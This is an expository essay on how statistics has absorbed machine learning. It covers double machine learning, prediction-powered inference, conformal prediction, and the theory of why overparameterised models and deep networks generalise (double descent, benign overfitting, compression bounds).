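Pearl's plan, in which a causal model determines what to estimate and a black box makes the predictions, describes much of what statisticians and econometricians (who develop statistical methods for economics) have built since about 2010. They use a random forest or a neural network within an analysis that ends in a confidence interval, and prove that the interval is valid without assuming that the algorithm describes nature. Breiman and his critics had argued mostly over which kind of model to prefer. The later work depends on distinguishing prediction from estimation, because an algorithm can predict very well and still estimate a particular quantity badly.

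### Why prediction is the easier task

Shmueli's point that a wrong model can predict better than the true one has an exact form for linear regression. Suppose that two variables, x₁ and x₂, both really affect an outcome. Shmueli gives the condition under which a model that leaves out x₂ makes better predictions:

σ² > β₂²·R

Here σ² is the noise variance, β₂ is the true effect of x₂, and R is the sum of squares of the part of x₂ that x₁ cannot predict. Suppose a study has 100 patients, σ² = 1, β₂ = 0.2, and an x₂ with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with x₁. Then R is about 100 × (1 − 0.81) = 19 and β₂²·R is 0.76, which is less than σ², so leaving out x₂ improves the predictions even though it is a real cause. With 1,000 patients, β₂²·R rises to 7.6, and the true model predicts better.

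Many researchers nevertheless treated explanatory success as evidence of predictive power. Shmueli and a colleague searched 1,072 papers published between 1990 and 2006 in two leading information systems journals. They found 52 empirical papers that claimed to predict something, but only seven had built or tested predictions properly.

Efron split the work of regression into prediction, estimation (learning the relationship behind the data) and attribution (deciding which individual variables matter). He used a small example to show that a much worse estimate can predict almost as well. Given 25 measurements from a normal distribution with variance 1 and an unknown mean, the sample average estimates the mean with an expected squared error of 0.04. The sample median's error is about 0.063, which is 57% larger. When either is used to predict a 26th measurement, that measurement's own variance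 of 1 is added to the error. The totals are 1.04 and 1.063, so the median does only 2% worse.

Attribution is harder still. Efron's forest for the prostate data misclassified one man in a random test half and used 348 of the 6,033 genes. He deleted those 348 and trained a new forest on the rest. The new forest used 364 other genes and made no mistakes. He deleted those as well, and the next forest made one mistake. Evidently many genes each carry a little information about the disease, so a forest can predict from almost any selection of them, and its list of important genes is close to arbitrary. In an idealised version of the problem with N uninformative genes, Efron found that accurate prediction requires on the order of √N informative genes, while effective attribution requires on the order of N.

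In *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) accepted many of these arguments but saw "more of a continuum" between the old methods and the new.

### Double machine learning

Dube and colleagues (2020) studied how strongly pay affects the speed at which workers take up jobs on MTurk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Better-paid tasks may also be longer or harder, so a plain comparison of high-paid and low-paid jobs could mix the effect of pay with the effect of difficulty. The researchers had each task's type, complexity and written description, but nobody has a theory of how the wording of a description affects the time a job takes to fill. They therefore used a model that is strict about pay and leaves everything else open:

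Y = θD + g(X) + U
D = m(X) + V

Y is the log of the time to fill the job, D is the log of the pay, X is everything known about the task, and U and V are error terms. The researchers want to estimate θ. The functions g and m can have any shape and are not of interest in themselves.

Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, set out a general way to estimate θ in such models:

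1. Divide the jobs at random into, say, five parts and set one part aside.
2. On the other four parts, train one model to predict Y from X and another to predict D from X. Random forests, boosting and neural networks are all allowed.
3. Apply both models to the part set aside and subtract their predictions. This leaves the time and the pay that the background variables did not predict.
4. Repeat until every part has had its turn, then regress the leftover times on the leftover pay. The slope is the estimate of θ.

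If both models are ordinary linear regressions fitted to all the data, the subtraction gives exactly the coefficient on pay from the usual regression of Y on pay and X. Double machine learning extends this standard result to algorithms that have no simple formula.

The subtraction makes the two models' errors multiply. Let a be the error in predicting Y and b the error in predicting D, both of which vary from job to job. The leftover time is then θV + U − a, and the leftover pay is V − b. The regression multiplies these together and averages. U and V average to zero whatever the background variables are, so every product of U or V with a or b averages out, and in a large sample the slope is close to

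(θ·E[V²] + E[ab]) / (E[V²] + E[b²])

where E means the average over jobs. Suppose V has variance 1 and both errors are typically 0.1. E[ab] is then at most 0.01, E[b²] is 0.01, and the bias in θ is of order 0.01. An analyst who skips the pay model would subtract an estimate of g(X) from Y and regress the remainder on pay itself. Pay depends on the background variables, so the error in that estimate does not cancel, and an error of 0.1 can produce a bias of order 0.1.

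With 10,000 jobs, and U and V both of variance 1, the standard error of the slope is about 0.01. A bias of 0.1 is ten standard errors, so a 95% interval would almost never contain the true effect. A bias of 0.01 is one standard error, and the interval would contain the true effect about 83% of the time. If both models reduced their errors to 0.05, the bias from E[ab] would be at most 0.0025, and the interval would contain the true effect about 94% of the time. The theory therefore usually assumes that prediction errors shrink faster than n^(−1/4), which is 0.1 when n is 10,000.

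The cancellation also requires the models to be fitted on different jobs from those on which the analyst uses them. Suppose overfitting moves a model's prediction for every training job a tenth of the way from the correct value towards the recorded outcome. The model still predicts very well, but all the leftover times shrink by a tenth, which shrinks the estimated effect of pay too. Fitting the models on some parts of the data and predicting on another removes this bias. Rotating the parts, which Chernozhukov and colleagues call cross-fitting, lets every job contribute to the final estimate.

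### Testing the ingredients

Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, tested these ingredients on simulated data modelled on 9,915 American households. They estimated how much eligibility for a 401(k), an employer's retirement savings plan, adds to a household's financial assets. The simulated average effect was about $6,889.

For a yes-or-no treatment like this one, double machine learning uses a slightly different formula. It predicts each household's assets with and without eligibility, averages the differences, and corrects the result using the prediction errors, with more weight on the errors of households whose eligibility status was unlikely given their characteristics. The researchers compared this with the predictions alone and with an older method that uses only the weights. All three used random forests, and the results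 are averages over 10,000 simulated datasets.

| Method | Bias | Share of 95% intervals containing the true effect |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | $595 | 83% |
| Weights only | $756 | 85% |
| Both, without cross-fitting | $142 | 91% |
| Both, with cross-fitting (double machine learning) | $47 | 94.5% |

These households had only a handful of recorded characteristics. In Bradic and Zhu's simulations with 20 characteristics, intervals from random forests did far worse, and they got worse as the sample grew. A likely reason is that the forests learned too slowly. If the error of each of the two models shrinks only like n^(−0.15), the bias from the product of those errors shrinks like n^(−0.3). The standard error shrinks like n^(−0.5), so the interval narrows faster than the bias disappears. Ahrens and colleagues warn that forests with default settings may learn too slowly for the theory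 to apply. They add that no known method learns fast enough when there are many background variables and the true relationship has no simplifying structure.

The results can also depend on choices that the data do not determine. Ahrens and colleagues reanalysed a survey of 656 households to estimate how a hospital admission changes a family's own medical spending. For one group of households, five random divisions of the same data gave estimated increases between $3,205 and $3,486, a spread of about 30% of a standard error. The choice of model mattered more. One survey round later, double machine learning estimated the same group's increase at $937, while the same formula with conventional linear and logistic models gave $2,534. Both estimates had standard errors of about $430.

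In the MTurk data, equally reasonable algorithms led to different conclusions about pay. Ahrens and colleagues advise repeating the analysis with several random divisions of the data and comparing several algorithms. That is sensible, but a reader of a published estimate often cannot tell how many other estimates the researchers could have reported.

### The assumption that no algorithm supplies

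Double machine learning estimates an effect only if X contains every common cause of the treatment and the outcome. Suppose that employers with good reputations pay more on MTurk, that their reputations also lead workers to take their jobs sooner, and that the data contain no information about reputation. The leftover pay then still depends on reputation, so the slope includes reputation's effect as well as pay's. Better algorithms can't fix this, because computing power cannot recover a target that the data do not determine, as Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI*.

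*Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning* (2024) includes simulations of this failure. Adding a hidden common cause biased every method, though the flexible ones less than the others. A further simulation replaced the common causes with variables that the treatment and the outcome both influence. On MTurk, the number of reviews a job collects might be such a variable, if both its pay and how quickly it fills affect reviews. Adjusting for these variables creates a false association, so the ranking reversed and the methods that adjusted better gave more biased estimates.

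It is therefore risky to give the algorithm hundreds of columns and trust it to find the right ones. *Double Machine Learning and Automated Confounder Selection* (2021) explains that harmful variables often correlate strongly with the treatment or the outcome, which is why an algorithm picks them. In its simulations, a few such variables were enough to distort the estimate. Measuring a common cause inaccurately similarly distorts the estimate, because part of the cause's influence stays in the residuals. *Measurement Error and Nonlinear Confounding* (2026) compares double machine learning on this problem with structural equation modelling, an older approach that can model measurement error.

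Applied researchers have still adopted double machine learning widely, and packages exist for Stata, R and Python. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) adapts it to the analysis of inequality. Unlike ordinary regression, double machine learning doesn't assume that the measured causes have linear effects, but it needs the same assumption about hidden causes.

### Many machine labels and a few human ones

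A similar correction helps when recording the outcome takes a lot of work. Suppose a hospital group wants to know what share of its discharge letters mention that the patient had stopped taking a prescribed drug. A nurse has time to read 200 letters. A language model can label another 20,000, but it makes mistakes, and nobody knows in advance whether they will make the estimated share too high or too low.

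Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues published a general solution in *Science* in 2023 under the name prediction-powered inference. For an average, the estimate is

average model label on the 20,000 letters + average of (nurse's label − model's label) on the 200

Suppose the model labels 52% of the 20,000 letters "yes". Among the 200 letters that the nurse also read, eight of its "yes" labels and two of its "no" labels are wrong. It therefore overstates the share by 6/200, or 3 percentage points, and the corrected estimate is 49%.

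The gain in precision comes from what the nurse's labels now have to measure. A yes-or-no outcome with a share near one half has a variance of about 0.25, so the nurse's 200 labels alone give a standard error of √(0.25/200), or about 0.035. The difference between the nurse's and the model's labels is zero for 190 of the 200 letters, and its variance is only about 0.05. The corrected estimate has a standard error of

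√(0.05/200 + 0.25/20,000) ≈ 0.016

To get the same precision without the model, the nurse would have to read about 950 letters.

The model's labels alone would give an even smaller standard error, about 0.0035, and a 95% interval from 51.3% to 52.7%. That interval is misleading because it ignores the model's bias, which does not shrink as the model reads more letters. The corrected interval is about 46% to 52%.

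The correction is valid for any model, even a bad one, as long as the nurse's letters are a random sample from the same collection and were not used to train the model. The guarantee fails if the nurse picks the letters that look interesting. It also fails if the model was trained on those 200 letters, because its errors on them would be too small, which would make the correction too small.

A valid estimate can still be imprecise. If the model labelled letters by tossing a coin, the difference between the two labels would have a variance of 0.5, and the standard error would rise to 0.05, which is worse than using the nurse's labels alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by multiplying the model's labels by a number between 0 and 1, chosen from the data, so that useless labels drop out. Estimating this number adds error, which matters when human labels are scarce. If the measurements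 follow a bell curve, then even with unlimited model labels, the tuned method is more precise than the human average only if the correlation between human and model labels exceeds 1/√(n − 2), where n is the number of human labels. This threshold is 0.07 for 200 human labels and 0.32 for 12.

Survey statisticians were using this idea long before it was called prediction-powered inference. They combine a cheap, inaccurate measurement on many cases with a careful one on a few, and call the result a difference estimator. The formula for the savings plan is also an average of predictions plus a correction for their average error. Prediction-powered inference extends the correction to quantities such as medians and regression coefficients, and was introduced when models had recently become able to label many kinds of data. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied it to deforestation measured from satellite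 images, among other examples. People who evaluate AI systems by having one model grade another's answers face the same problem as the hospital, and a few hundred human grades would let them correct the result.

### Conformal prediction

A doctor who wants to know how long one particular patient will stay in hospital needs an interval for that patient, not a confidence interval for an average. Conformal prediction gives an interval for one new case around the output of any model. Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed it from the late 1990s in the computer science department at Royal Holloway, University of London. Statisticians, including Wasserman, took it up in the 2010s.

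The simplest version uses a model that is already trained and a set of past cases that it did not train on:

1. Take 99 past patients and record the size of the model's error for each, in days.
2. Sort the errors and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3 days.
3. For a new patient whose predicted stay is 4.5 days, report the interval from 1.5 to 7.5 days.

This interval contains the true stay with probability 90% if the new patient comes from the same source as the other 99. In that case, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the errors are ranked from smallest to largest, so it falls within the first 90 places 90% of the time. Ties can only raise this probability. For n past cases and a coverage of 1 − α, the rule uses the error in place (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

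The argument holds without a bell curve, a data model, a large sample or a good prediction model. A poor model has large past errors, so its intervals are wide. The assumption that old and new cases come from one source is close to Vapnik's. But Vapnik bounded the worst-case error of a whole collection of rules, while conformal prediction measures the errors of one trained model. Its intervals are therefore usually tight enough to use.

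The 90% is an average over all patients. If the intervals contain the true stay for 97% of routine patients, who make up four fifths of the total, but for only 62% of complicated patients, the overall figure is still 90%. Doctors are likely to consult the intervals most often for the complicated patients. Calibrating separately for each known group solves this when the groups are large enough, but no method can guarantee useful intervals with 90% coverage for every possible kind of patient without further assumptions. The 90% is also an average over possible sets of past cases. With 99 past cases, the true coverage of the resulting intervals typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points.

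The guarantee no longer holds when new cases differ from old ones. Suppose the model's errors follow a bell curve around zero, and the hospital then starts admitting patients for whom the typical error is twice as large. The interval that used to contain 90% of outcomes now contains about 59%, and the drop does not show up in the calculation itself.

Efron's simulated example shows how easily a change in the data over time can go unnoticed. In it, 400 people joined a study, one a day, alternating between treatment and control. Each of 200 genes responded to treatment only during occasional 30-day episodes. A random forest trained to predict each person's group had an error rate of 19% when the test days were chosen at random, and about 45% when they were the last 80 days. Past cases chosen at random from the training period would have suggested the lower rate, and conformal prediction would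 have based its intervals on those cases.

Statisticians have proposed ways to correct prediction intervals when new cases differ from past ones. One method gives more weight to past cases that resemble the new ones, but the analyst must know how the mix of cases has changed. Another widens the intervals after each miss and narrows them after each success. In the long run, these intervals contain the true outcome at the intended rate, but the method gives no guarantee for the next patient.

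*An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (Ji, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) includes conformal prediction among the methods statisticians could use to make language models more trustworthy. The likely obstacle is that conformal prediction assumes all the data come from a single source, whereas the questions people ask a chatbot change from month to month, often because the chatbot has improved.

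### Using machine learning or shaping it

*Efron Updates breiman's "two cultures" essay*, a reply to Efron's article on the blog Mad (Data) Scientist, called the gap between the fields "as wide today as ever". The blogger thought the gap had little to do with formulas and much to do with sampling variation, which statisticians put at the centre of their work and machine-learning people mostly ignore. The blogger based this on machine-learning people's writings and on conversations with them over the years, not on a systematic survey. Still, double machine learning, prediction-powered inference and conformal prediction all address this complaint by adding a justified statement of uncertainty to algorithms that come without one.

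These methods add statistical guarantees without changing the prediction algorithm. Their proofs hold for whichever algorithm a researcher prefers, although double machine learning requires it to be accurate enough. The methods have lasted partly because an economist can replace a random forest with a language model without new theory. But for the same reason, people who build prediction algorithms don't need to change anything. The methods have mainly influenced economists, doctors and survey researchers, who can now use machine learning and still report a valid interval. That is a substantial achievement for statistics, but statisticians are mostly using machine learning here rather than shaping it.

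Stefan Wager and Susan Athey changed the random forest so that its predictions would support confidence intervals. Each of their trees uses some cases to choose its questions and different cases to calculate its answers. This leaves less data for each step but gives the forest a usable theory. Someone competing for the lowest test error would have no reason to make that trade. Computer scientists started conformal prediction and helped develop prediction-powered inference, so the two fields were working on the same problem in both cases.

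Efron called the reunification of the fields "aspirational". Much of the recent work on algorithms had come from outside statistics, but he expected future progress, especially in making the algorithms fit for science, to depend heavily on statisticians. Experience with double machine learning partly supports him. Economists who tried standard algorithms found that default settings designed for prediction could be too slow or too unstable for estimating an effect, and statisticians are working out which settings are suitable.

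## Deep learning and the warning about overfitting

When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the Harvard statistician Xihong Lin assumed that it must be overfitting. Lin described this reaction at the 2024 Joint Statistical Meetings, and the transcript appears in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI* (Donoho, Kang and colleagues, 2026). GPT-3, the model that ChatGPT grew out of, has about 175 billion parameters. Lin took this to be far more than the sample size and could not see how such a model could work. Engineers, Lin said, make a system work first and then find out why. Cox similarly proposed his method for survival data about ten years before the formal theory was developed.

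Lin was applying the long-standing expectation that adding parameters eventually makes predictions worse. *The Elements of Statistical Learning*, the standard textbook by Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, warns that a model with zero training error "will typically generalize poorly".

The premise of "far more parameters than data" was doubtful for language models. Barak had pointed out on Windows on Theory that even the largest ones learn from datasets bigger than the models. GPT-3 trained on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), nearly two for every parameter. Tokens from one document are related, so this count overstates the sample, but it is still a long way from the premise. The networks that broke the rule were smaller ones for recognising images, many of which are overparameterised, meaning they have more parameters than training cases.

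### The case against neural networks in 1992

In 1992, Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat based their argument against neural networks on the trade-off between bias and variance. A general-purpose network can approximate almost any relationship, so its bias is small. But this flexibility also makes its predictions change a great deal from one training set to the next, and only an enormous training set would bring the variance down. They judged the networks of the day "largely inadequate for difficult problems in machine perception and machine learning", and thought designers should build the important properties in by hand.

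One such property is that a cat remains a cat when it moves to another corner of the photograph. Convolutional networks have this built in, because they apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, do not have it built in when they process images and must learn it from data. Wilson (2025) says in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that trained vision transformers can still respond more consistently to shifted images than convolutional networks, whose built-in constraint is imperfect in practice.

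Barak calls Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat completely wrong in hindsight. That is a fair judgement of their forecast but a little harsh on their reasoning, because the decomposition of error into bias and variance is an identity and still holds. Their mistake was to expect that variance necessarily grows with a model's flexibility, whatever method chooses among the functions the model can represent.

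Some people already doubted this. In 1995 Breiman published a list of theoretical questions that had occurred to him while refereeing papers for NIPS, including why heavily parameterised neural networks don't overfit. The same year, the physicist David MacKay wrote that Bayesians commonly fitted models with more parameters than data points. Their prior distributions pull the estimates towards less extreme values, as in the example of the four patients, so the number of parameters matters less.

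### Networks that memorise random labels

Statisticians paid little attention to Breiman's question for two decades, until *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) made it hard to avoid.

The experiment adapted the randomisation test, an old statistical tool. The researchers took CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 50,000 images for training. They replaced each training label with a random one, so that a picture of a dog might be labelled an aeroplane, and trained the same networks with the same settings. The new labels had no relation to the images, so a network could fit them only by memorising them. The results below are for training without the usual safeguards against overfitting.

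| Network | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional (Inception), 1.65 million parameters | true | 100% | 85.8% |
| Same | random | 100% | 9.8% |
| Fully connected, 1.74 million parameters | true | 100% | 52.4% |
| Same | random | 100% | 10.5% |

On ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, a network fitted 95.2% of more than a million random labels.

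These runs ruled out several explanations. A VC bound depends only on the set of functions the network can represent and the number of cases, and both were the same for true and random labels. Any such bound must allow for the 90-point gap between training and test accuracy on random labels, so it cannot explain why the gap on true labels was only 14 points.

Regularisation, the general name for techniques that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely, did not explain it either. The researchers tried two common techniques on the convolutional network: penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped copies of the images. Using both raised test accuracy from 85.8% to 89.1%, a useful gain, but the network already worked well without them.

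The two networks in the table also have nearly the same number of parameters and the same perfect training accuracy, yet one is far better on new images, so neither parameter count nor training accuracy predicts how well a network will do. Fitting the training set with zero error is called interpolation, and a large network can do it in countless ways, not all of them useful on new images. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the training procedure itself favours the better ones.

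Some readers took the result as a refutation of classical theory. A LessWrong retrospective, *the paper that killed deep learning theory*, argues that if the VC bounds were close to tight, no network with even 100,000 parameters should be useful on new data. But the bounds concern the worst possible source of data. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) points out that the theorems guarantee good performance for simple collections of rules and do not imply that complex collections will fail. The expectation of failure came from statistical experience, mostly with small samples and few parameters. Some statisticians were puzzled by the result. One respondent on a Columbia statistics blog, in *Thinking about statistical modeling, overfitting, and generalization error* (2023), admitted not quite understanding what Zhang and colleagues were doing and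 questioned their definition of regularisation.

### Error that falls twice

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues reported that test error can fall, rise and then fall again as a model grows. The first fall and rise follow the textbook curve. Error peaked near the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model is just large enough to fit every training case, and then fell again in larger models, sometimes below its earlier minimum. They called this double descent and found it in small neural networks and random forests, among other methods.

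Double descent was less new than it seemed. *A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (2020) cites relevant papers from 1989 to 2000, which appeared in physics journals and at pattern-recognition meetings, where few statisticians would have seen them.

In their experiments with forests, Belkin and colleagues first enlarged a single tree until it fitted the training set, then added more trees. Alicia Curth and colleagues objected in 2023 that enlarging a tree and adding trees are different kinds of growth, and that the error follows an ordinary U shape when plotted against a better measure of complexity. Averaging more trees lowers variance, as Breiman knew. Sterkenburg and colleagues note that this objection did not cover deep networks.

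Lin later turned to double descent and concluded that some of what statisticians learn in graduate school may not always hold. But if language models have more data than parameters, double descent is a poor explanation of ChatGPT. It explains why a model need not fail once it has enough parameters to fit its training data exactly, not why a model with fewer parameters works so well.

### The formula for linear regression

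*Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation* (Hastie, Montanari and colleagues, 2019) showed the second descent in linear regression, the most familiar model in statistics. Hastie was revisiting a warning about overfitting from his textbook. The *Annals of Statistics* published the paper in 2022.

If a regression has more coefficients than training cases, infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the data exactly. Hastie and colleagues studied the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, the minimum-norm solution. Gradient descent, which lowers the training error in small steps, reaches this solution if every coefficient starts at zero.

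A small example shows how extra features can help or hurt prediction. Suppose there is one training case, its features all equal 1, and its outcome is 2. In new cases the features vary independently around zero with variance 1. If the 2 is pure noise, a model with one feature fits a coefficient of 2, which adds 4 to the expected squared error on new cases. With 100 features, the minimum-norm solution sets every coefficient to 0.02, which still fits the training case exactly but adds only 100 × 0.02² = 0.04. If the 2 is instead the real effect of the first feature, the model with 100 features misses nearly all of it, because it estimates that effect as 0.02.

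The general formula has the same two parts. Let g be the number of parameters per training case, s the noise variance, and r the signal strength, which is the variance in the outcome that the features produce. The features are independent, have equal variance, and include everything that affects the outcome apart from noise. The risk is the expected squared error on a new case, leaving out that case's own noise. In large samples it approaches

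s·g/(1 − g) when g is below 1

r(1 − 1/g) + s/(g − 1) when g is above 1

Below the threshold, the estimates are unbiased and all their error comes from noise. Near g = 1, essentially one set of coefficients fits the data, and it has to reproduce all the noise, often with enormous values. Above the threshold, n cases give information about only n of the p directions in which the coefficients might point, so the minimum-norm solution recovers only a share 1/g of the signal on average. But the noise is spread over more coefficients and adds less error.

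The table uses s = 1 and r = 5. Its last column is for ridge regression, a method from 1970 that penalises large squared coefficients and need not fit the data exactly. The values in that column come from the same theory, with the best possible penalty.

| g | Lost signal | Effect of noise | Risk | Risk with best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 | 1.6 |
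| 1.1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.1 | 4.6 | 4.6 |

Past the threshold the risk does fall again, from 10.5 to a minimum of about 3.47 at g = 1.8, but ordinary regression has a lower risk whenever g is below about 0.78. Beyond 1.8 the risk climbs towards 5, the result of ignoring the features and always predicting the average. With the best ridge penalty the peak vanishes and risk only rises with g. In this setting, the traditional advice to keep models small and regularise them is right, and the peak comes from fitting the data exactly.

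Each row of the table is a different problem, because the true relationship gains parameters along with the model. The table therefore doesn't show the effect of adding useful features to a model that lacked them.

### When more parameters do help

Hastie and colleagues therefore considered a modeller whose features carry only part of the signal. Call the missing part m. Because the features are independent, the missing part behaves like extra noise, and above the threshold the risk becomes

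m + (r − m)(1 − 1/g) + (m + s)/(g − 1)

Adding features now reduces m. Suppose the missing share of the signal is 1/(1 + g), one of a family of curves they examined, and keep s = 1 and r = 5. The risk is 7.7 at g = 0.5 and 36.4 at g = 1.1, then falls to 4.6 at around g = 5.5 before slowly rising again. No regression with fewer parameters than cases beats 5, the risk from ignoring the features, so the best unpenalised model is an interpolating one. But it is only 8% better than ignoring the features, and a tuned ridge penalty does better.

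Their third case is closer to images and text. The outcome depends on a few hidden variables, and every feature is a noisy reading of them, much as thousands of pixels reflect the position and lighting of one object. Each further feature adds information about the same few variables, and the noise in the readings averages out. Past the threshold, the risk falls steadily as the model grows. For very large models the best ridge penalty shrinks to zero, so fitting the data exactly does not increase the risk.

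In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out general conditions under which fitting noisy data exactly does almost no harm to predictions. They describe the data by directions, which are weighted combinations of features. Cases vary a lot along strong directions and only a little along weak ones. A few strong directions must carry the signal, and there must be far more weak directions than training cases. The minimum-norm solution can then spread the noise across the weak directions, which barely affect predictions.

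Up to a constant factor, the harm from noise is the noise variance multiplied by

k/n + n/R

where n is the number of cases, k the number of strong directions and R the effective number of weak ones. With 1,000 cases, ten strong directions and 100,000 equally weak ones, this is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. The weak directions must also have little variance in total compared with n, or they would absorb signal as well as noise. In the table above all directions were equally strong, which is why hiding the noise there also meant losing the signal.

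Cox had thought perfect separation of the classes insecure, and these results show when that suspicion of a perfect fit is justified. A perfect fit is harmless only under demanding conditions. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) proves that if the true relationship isn't linear, the minimum-norm solution will generally not approach the best linear prediction, however much data there is, so we should not expect benign overfitting in linear regression as a rule. Statisticians have since extended the analysis to boosting and to classifiers with the widest margin, and *The distribution of Ridgeless least squares interpolators* (2023) cites several of these studies.

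The link to neural networks is partial. When a network is very wide, its weights may hardly change during training, and it then behaves like a linear regression on a huge set of fixed features. Hastie and colleagues stress that their results are relevant to networks of this kind, and that real networks also learn the features. Barak thinks this feature learning is the main thing to explain.

### Barak: training as teaching

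In the 2022 post that compared training to a student practising a skill, Barak set aside the puzzle about parameters and cases and argued that deep networks are special because they are big in absolute terms, whether or not they are big compared with their training sets. Preetum Nakkiran, Behnam Neyshabur and Hanie Sedghi had trained some networks many times over on a limited set of images and others once through a stream of fresh images. The two groups behaved similarly, although only the first could memorise its images.

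Barak's main example is self-supervised learning. A network first trains on data without labels, for instance by filling in hidden parts of an image. Researchers then use labelled cases to fit a simple linear classifier to the network's internal outputs. The second step is ordinary statistics. Barak sees the "magic" in the first step, which has no particular outcome to predict and produces a representation useful for many later tasks. Barak and colleagues also joined the early layers of a self-supervised network to the late layers of one trained on labels, and the combination lost little accuracy. Networks trained on labels may therefore generalise well partly because they, too, end in a simple classifier applied to a good representation.

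Training a model resembles teaching a student in other ways too. In the textbook account, if n cases bring a classifier to 90% accuracy, reaching 95% takes about 3n more, and progress slows steadily. Students sometimes improve suddenly instead, when an idea clicks. Barak saw similar jumps in PaLM, a Google language model, though the comparison covered only three model sizes. Meta's engineers changed the optimisation algorithm partway through training a large model, according to the log they kept. Teachers often change methods, but someone fitting a curve would have little reason to do so.

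Barak's argument clearly identifies what the regression formulas leave out. It is weaker as an explanation, because it doesn't predict how much data a skill requires or when a network will fail to acquire one. Barak acknowledges this and doubts that a full theory of deep learning exists. Statistics still applies under the analogy, because a network that has learned a skill has an error rate on new problems, and someone has to estimate it from a sample.

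### Wilson: the old theory was enough

Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, agrees that learned representations set neural networks apart. But Wilson thinks that overparameterisation, double descent and the fitting of random labels are neither unique to neural networks nor mysterious, and that decades-old theory explains them.

Wilson's simplest example is a polynomial with powers of x up to 150, fitted with a penalty that grows with the power. If the data lie on a line, the exact fit with the smallest penalty is that line, so the fitted model is a line even though 149 higher powers are available. If the data are pure noise, the fitted model uses the high powers and matches the noise exactly. Like the networks of Zhang and colleagues, it can memorise any data, but it does so only when no simpler function fits. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias, meaning that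 the model favours some functions over others that fit equally well, without ruling any out.

The old theory is a relative of the bound for 1,000 rules that appeared earlier with Vapnik's work. That bound gave each rule an equal share of the allowed risk of failure. The shares can be unequal, provided that the analyst fixes them before seeing the data and they add up to at most 1. If rule h has share P(h), then with probability at least 1 − d every rule satisfies

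true error ≤ training error + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/d)) / (2n) )

The size of the collection no longer appears. A natural choice is to give larger shares to rules with shorter descriptions. A rule h that fits in a file of C bits then gets a share P(h) of about 2⁻ᶜ, so ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69·C.

For CIFAR-10, with n = 50,000, the margin is below 100% only if the file is smaller than about 144,000 bits, or 18 kilobytes. The convolutional network's 1.65 million weights would normally take up about 53 million bits, so the bound is useful only if someone can compress the network drastically. In 2022, Sanae Lotfi and colleagues compressed a network with millions of parameters enough to guarantee, with 95% probability, an error of at most 16.6%, whereas a VC bound for a network of that size would be worthless.

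This theory also passes the test that VC theory failed. Recording a random choice among ten labels takes about 3.3 bits, so recording 50,000 of them takes about 166,000. A network that has memorised those labels takes at least that many bits to describe, so the margin exceeds 100%, as it should for a network that has learned nothing.

The theory does less well when some labels are wrong. Suppose each label has a 10% chance of being replaced by a random wrong one. Recording these mistakes takes about 0.79 bits per case, and an interpolating model must record all of them. The margin is then at least √(0.79 × 0.69/2), or about 52%, however large the training set. The best possible error is 10%, and benign overfitting means coming close to that. The bound therefore accounts well for networks that fit clean data, but only loosely for those that fit noisy labels without much harm. The linear results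 of Bartlett and colleagues are sharper for noisy labels, but they apply to a much simpler model.

Wilson also disputes that the training procedure is what selects good solutions. In one set of experiments, researchers drew a network's weights at random until they found a set with low training error, and these networks predicted new cases about as well as trained ones. The method is practical only for very small problems, but the results suggest that among the weights that fit the data, those that generalise well may be the most common. If so, enlarging a network could help by making them more common still. Wilson calls it a "fascinating open question" why larger networks seem biased towards more compressible solutions.

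### What the theory still lacks in 2026

Sterkenburg and colleagues, philosophers of science writing in August 2026, think that explanations like Wilson's leave out a step. In Vapnik's theory, "simple" describes a whole collection of rules, and theorems connect that simplicity to small gaps between training and test error, whatever the source of the data. In the newer accounts, it describes a single fitted function that, for example, is smooth, has small coefficients or compresses well. They know of no comparable theorem for this kind of simplicity, which also depends on the language of description. The family of curves sin(ax) looks simple because it has one parameter, yet its VC dimension is infinite.

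They anticipate the reply that the compression bound is such a theorem, and answer that the bound is tight only when short descriptions fit the data, which is an assumption about the world. Wilson cites evidence for this assumption from work which found that neural networks and real datasets both lean towards short descriptions. That makes the assumption plausible for photographs and text, but it does not establish that a hospital's readmission records are of the same kind. On readmission records, a deep network came last in the comparison by Emi-Johnson and Nkrumah.

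Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), who work on deep learning theory, write in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that understanding "remains primitive", that engineers still find training methods largely by trial and error, and that theory plays little part in daily practice. They accept the statistical explanation that networks favour simple functions, but consider it incomplete until someone shows how training on natural data produces that preference.

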